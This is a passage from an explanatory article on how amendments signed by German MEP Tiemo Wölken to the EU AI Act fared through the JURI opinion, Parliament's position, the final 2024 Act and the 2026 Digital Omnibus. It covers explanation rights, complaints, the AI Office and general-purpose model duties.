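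Three liberals, Hahn, Ilhan Kyuchyuk and Nicola Beer, proposed a similar plan in Amendment 498. It also made whoever adapted the system responsible and required the original developer to share information, but it protected the developer's trade secrets and did not require registration. Złotowski's Amendment 763 also put the responsibility on whoever used the system for a regulated purpose, but it included no duty to share information.

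All three approaches assume that the danger comes mainly from the final use. This works well for the recruitment start-up, but less well if a flaw in the original model reaches hundreds of products, because each adapter would have to look for the same flaw with less knowledge than the company that caused it. It is also unclear what would happen if a recruiter pasted CVs into a general chatbot, since the recruiter may not have "adapted" anything. The main safeguard in that case would have been the self-assessment for deployers.

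All of these amendments predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. They show that members already saw general-purpose AI and generated text as problems for the law before systems like ChatGPT came to dominate the negotiations.

### The dispute over foundation models

By November 2023 the main question was whether the law should regulate foundation models, the large, broadly trained models that many applications run on. Parliament's position already included rules for them.

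Germany, France and Italy opposed this in a joint paper, as Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported on 20 November, less than three weeks before the final deal. They rejected statutory rules for these models as untested and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for an interim period. Wölken's party then led the German government.

The package he had signed also relied on mandatory codes of conduct, but its codes would have shown how companies complied with binding principles, while the three governments wanted codes instead of statutory rules. Amendment 760 would also have put the duty to share information into law. On this point the 2022 package is closer to Parliament's position than to Berlin's, although it would have required much less of the companies that build the models. The package is weak evidence of what Wölken thought twenty months later, when both the technology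 and the proposals had changed.

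## How much of this reached the final law, and how did he judge the compromise?

Three of the main proposals Wölken signed reached the AI Act in a recognisable form: AI literacy, collective action by consumers, and a duty on developers of general-purpose AI to share information. The negotiators also kept the right to an explanation, the right to complain and the risk assessment by deployers, but made all three much narrower. They dropped the binding principles for every AI system, the new agency, the right to take an authority to court and the entry on online advertising. Wölken has made no known public statement on the result.

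The table compares the proposals with JURI's September 2022 opinion, Parliament's June 2023 position (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023), and the final Act.

| Proposal | JURI opinion, 2022 | Parliament's position, 2023 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding principles for all AI | Six principles, voluntary outside high-risk AI | Six principles, "best efforts" | Dropped: non-binding recital |
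| AI literacy for staff | Yes | Yes | Adopted |
| Risk assessment by all deployers | High-risk systems only | Nearly all stand-alone high-risk systems | Narrowed: mainly public services, credit, life and health insurance |
| Right to an explanation | All systems | High-risk systems, on request | Narrowed: most listed high-risk uses |
| Complaint with deadlines | Yes | Yes, but no deadline for a decision | Narrowed: no deadlines |
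| Court action against an authority | Yes | Yes | Dropped |
| Collective action by consumers | Yes | Yes | Adopted |
| European agency | Independent Board, agency to be considered later | Independent AI Office | Dropped: AI Office inside the Commission |
| Biometric identification: trained reviewers, virtual spaces | Trained reviewers only | Full ban on live identification in public | Partly adopted: trained reviewers, with exceptions |
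| Online advertising as high-risk | No | No | Dropped |
| General-purpose AI: information and registration | Information, plus most high-risk requirements | Broad duties for foundation models | Partly adopted: information, no general registration |

Wölken and his co-signatories did not necessarily write the parts of the law that match their amendments, since other members and outside organisations had asked for several of the same things. For example, the European consumer organisation BEUC writes in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that it successfully called for the right to an explanation.

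### How the principles lost their force

The Social Democrats had wanted nine binding principles. JURI's compromise had six. Its Article 4a first required everyone who provides or uses AI to respect them, but the next paragraph removed most of that obligation. Providers and users of high-risk systems would comply by meeting the high-risk requirements, and for all other systems the article only "strongly encouraged" voluntary application. Codes of conduct also became voluntary again, although a provider that adopted one would still have had to name someone to monitor it.

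The committee, with Wölken's vote, had therefore already given up binding rules for low-risk AI, the most ambitious part of the package, before the lead committees settled their text. Parliament weakened the principles further in June 2023, asking companies only for their "best efforts" and adding that the principles could be applied "without creating new obligations". The final Act mentions them in a recital, which refers to seven principles that a Commission expert group published in 2019. JURI had also cited that group's work, so the list did not originate with the Social Democrats.

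The opinion the European Parliament published still contains a trace of the Social Democrats' draft. One amendment refers to a "trustworthy AI technical assessment" under Article 4a, and another would have companies register its outcome. The Social Democrats' Article 4a included this assessment, but JURI's does not. The drafters most likely used parts of the package and forgot to remove these references when they cut the duty to carry out the assessment.

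Much more of the AI literacy proposal reached the final law. JURI and Parliament both adopted articles very similar to Amendment 505, and the final Article 4 required providers and deployers to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. From February 2025, this duty applied to every AI system, including low-risk ones. The negotiators also kept the whistleblower protection that the Social Democrats had requested.

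### Wölken's version of the right to an explanation

JURI's text on the right to an explanation is closer to the amendment Wölken signed alone than to the one by García del Blanco and Repasi. It includes the two exceptions in his version and omits the law enforcement exception his colleagues wanted. The committee may have had its own reasons, but this is the only known case where its text matches Wölken's position rather than that of his group's shadow rapporteur.

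JURI also went further than Wölken in one respect, since people would have received the explanation with the decision, even for high-risk systems, without having to ask. But a recital made a large concession in allowing a clear statement to suffice if a system's decisions could not be explained beyond the initial input data. Authorities were supposed to take the missing explanation into account when handling complaints. Even so, a company could have escaped the main duty by buying a system whose decisions nobody could explain.

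Parliament narrowed the right to an explanation so that it covered only high-risk systems and people had to request one. It also removed the exception for people who had agreed not to receive an explanation.

The final version is Article 86. According to the *Article 86* page on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, it covers the high-risk uses listed in the Act except critical infrastructure. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's "main elements". Parliament had also wanted an explanation of the input data, but the final text omits this.

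Article 86 itself has no police exception, which matches Wölken's version, but EU or national law can restrict the right if the restriction complies with EU law. Wölken's amendment would also have required any such law to provide other suitable safeguards, so the final Act makes it easier for a government to exempt its police or welfare offices.

### What the rejected applicant gets

The woman whom an AI system ranked 85th out of 400 applicants has some rights under the final Act. Recruitment is still a high-risk use, and the employer must tell her it is using such a system on her. She can then ask for an explanation.

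She may learn less than she would have under Wölken's amendment, which expressly covered the weight of each main factor and any important inference about her. An employer could argue that the "main elements" of the decision are only her qualifications and her rank.

The employer might also argue that a recruiter made the decision. A recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86* describes the right as covering decisions based "mainly" on a system's output. This argument would be weak in her case, since the recruiter read only the top 20 applications, not hers. It would be much stronger against someone ranked 15th whose application the recruiter read and rejected. Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right, so she may have to rely on data protection law instead.

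A person who suspects discrimination can complain to a market surveillance authority, which checks whether products comply with the law. Article 85, quoted in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, gives this right to anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the article does not give the complainant a hearing, a deadline or a decision on their own case. JURI had adopted all three, with the same three- and six-month time limits as the amendment Wölken signed. The final article is much closer to the Council's position of December 2022, which also contained a simple right to complain.

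She also has no right under the Act to take an authority to court for failing to act, although national law may give her one. JURI's version of that right was generous, but it confusingly listed repair, replacement and price reductions among the remedies. These make sense against the seller of a faulty product but hardly against a public authority.

A private employer also does not normally have to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights. Parliament had wanted deployers of nearly all stand-alone high-risk systems to make such an assessment, and would have barred them from using a system if they could not find a way to reduce the risks. The final law requires the assessment mainly from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. If the woman had applied to a city council, the council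 would have had to carry it out.

### An AI Office inside the Commission

JURI did not adopt the Social Democrats' proposal for an agency, but it gave the Board several of the agency's features. The Board would have had legal personality, its own secretariat and the power to settle disputes between national authorities with a binding decision within three months. The Commission would have had to consider within three years of the Act's application whether an agency was needed.

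Parliament then proposed an AI Office. According to *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a summary on the European Parliament's legislative website, the office would have been an independent EU body in Brussels, accountable to Parliament and the Council. It would have coordinated joint investigations and mediated serious disagreements between authorities.

The final Act has an AI Office, but it is part of the Commission. A separate Board of member state representatives mainly gives advice. When member states disagree about taking a system off the market, the Commission normally has six months to decide, rather than the three Parliament wanted. Amendment 854 also set a six-month deadline, but it would have given the decision to the agency.

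The AI Office is less independent than the agency Wölken supported, but more powerful in one area. The Commission can use it to investigate and fine companies that build general-purpose AI models, whereas the agency would have left enforcement against private companies mainly to national authorities. The Act also requires the Commission to evaluate by August 2028 whether the office needs more powers and resources, which keeps part of JURI's idea of a later review.

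### Biometrics, advertising and AI models

JURI proposed no changes to the article on banned practices. Parliament went much further than anything Wölken had signed in the committee, proposing to ban live biometric identification in public spaces for companies as well as the police, and to allow analysis of recorded footage only for serious crimes and with a judge's approval.

In December 2023 the negotiators broadly restored the Commission's three exceptions for the police, with stricter conditions than the Commission had proposed. Parliament had already dropped the Social Democrats' proposal to extend the ban to virtual spaces, since its own definition covers only physical places.

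Their demand for trained reviewers survived almost word for word. JURI copied it from Amendment 685, and the final Article 14 requires two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" to confirm a match. That wording may not have come from the amendment, though, because the Commission had already used it about human oversight in a 2021 recital. Where the two-person check would be disproportionate, the final article also lets EU or national law waive it for police, border and asylum authorities, whose mistakes can do the most harm.

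The final law does not classify online advertising in general as a high-risk use. Parliament added two related uses to the list, systems meant to influence voters and the recommender systems of major social media platforms, but only the first is in the final law. The list also includes AI that places targeted job advertisements, which gives some protection to a woman if a system never shows her engineering vacancies. But the Commission's original proposal already covered job advertisements in its entry on recruitment.

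The final law kept a limited version of the rule on labelling generated text. Deployers must label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. They do not have to name whoever generated it, which Amendment 752 and JURI's opinion would have required.

JURI wanted to go further on general-purpose AI than the Social Democrats had proposed. Its opinion would have made the original developer meet most of the high-risk requirements if others could use the system for a high-risk purpose, and guard against foreseeable misuse. Parliament replaced this with special rules for foundation models, including risk tests, controls on training data, public registration and a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

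The final Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give technical information to the companies that build on them, which was the core of Amendment 760. These developers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Only developers of the most powerful models must test for and reduce systemic risks. A start-up that turns a general-purpose system into a tool for ranking applicants normally becomes the provider of a high-risk system, much as the Social Democrats had wanted. Germany, France and Italy failed to keep the duties on model developers out of the law, although developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply.

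### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the Act for the first time with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law meant to make the rules simpler to apply. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's article *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

The change that most affects the surviving proposals is that companies no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff, only to take measures to support its development. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) justify this by citing the burden on smaller companies, one of the main objections to the 2022 package. According to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), an article from a learning platform, employers need not guarantee that each person reaches a certain level. The Commission and the member states must now support these efforts,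 which restores a part of Amendment 505 that the 2024 version of Article 4 had left out.

The omnibus also postpones the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026, so the rejected applicant has to wait longer before the employer must inform her. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, and its wording is unchanged. But the right it grants applies only to high-risk systems, so an employer could dispute whether she can use it before the postponed rules apply.

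The EU also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose and those whose providers have not taken reasonable precautions against it. It is due to apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados. The 2022 package had no similar ban and dealt with deepfakes through labels, which do little for someone whose fake nude picture is circulating online.

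The Act now has an Article 4a as well, which allows companies to process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to find and correct bias in AI systems. It is unrelated to the principles.

Parliament voted on the omnibus on 16 June 2026. Wölken is not known to have taken a public position on it.

### Wölken's view of the deal

Table.Media's *Political agreement on the AI Act* (2023) reported that Benifei and Tudorache presented the December 2023 deal for Parliament at a midnight press conference with Carme Artigas, the Council's negotiator. There is no known statement by Wölken on the deal, either from then or from after the final vote. He may well have commented in a local interview or on social media, but no such comment has become part of the public discussion of the law.

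Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. These totals do not show how Wölken voted, and he is not known to have explained his vote. Even a vote in favour would not show what he thought of the individual compromises, because members had to accept or reject the negotiated text as a whole. Benifei's support for the deal and the views of other German Social Democrats do not establish Wölken's own view.

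His last known position on the content of the law is therefore his vote for JURI's opinion in September 2022. That text already lacked the agency and the binding rules for low-risk AI, but it still set deadlines for complaints and let people take an authority that failed to act to court.
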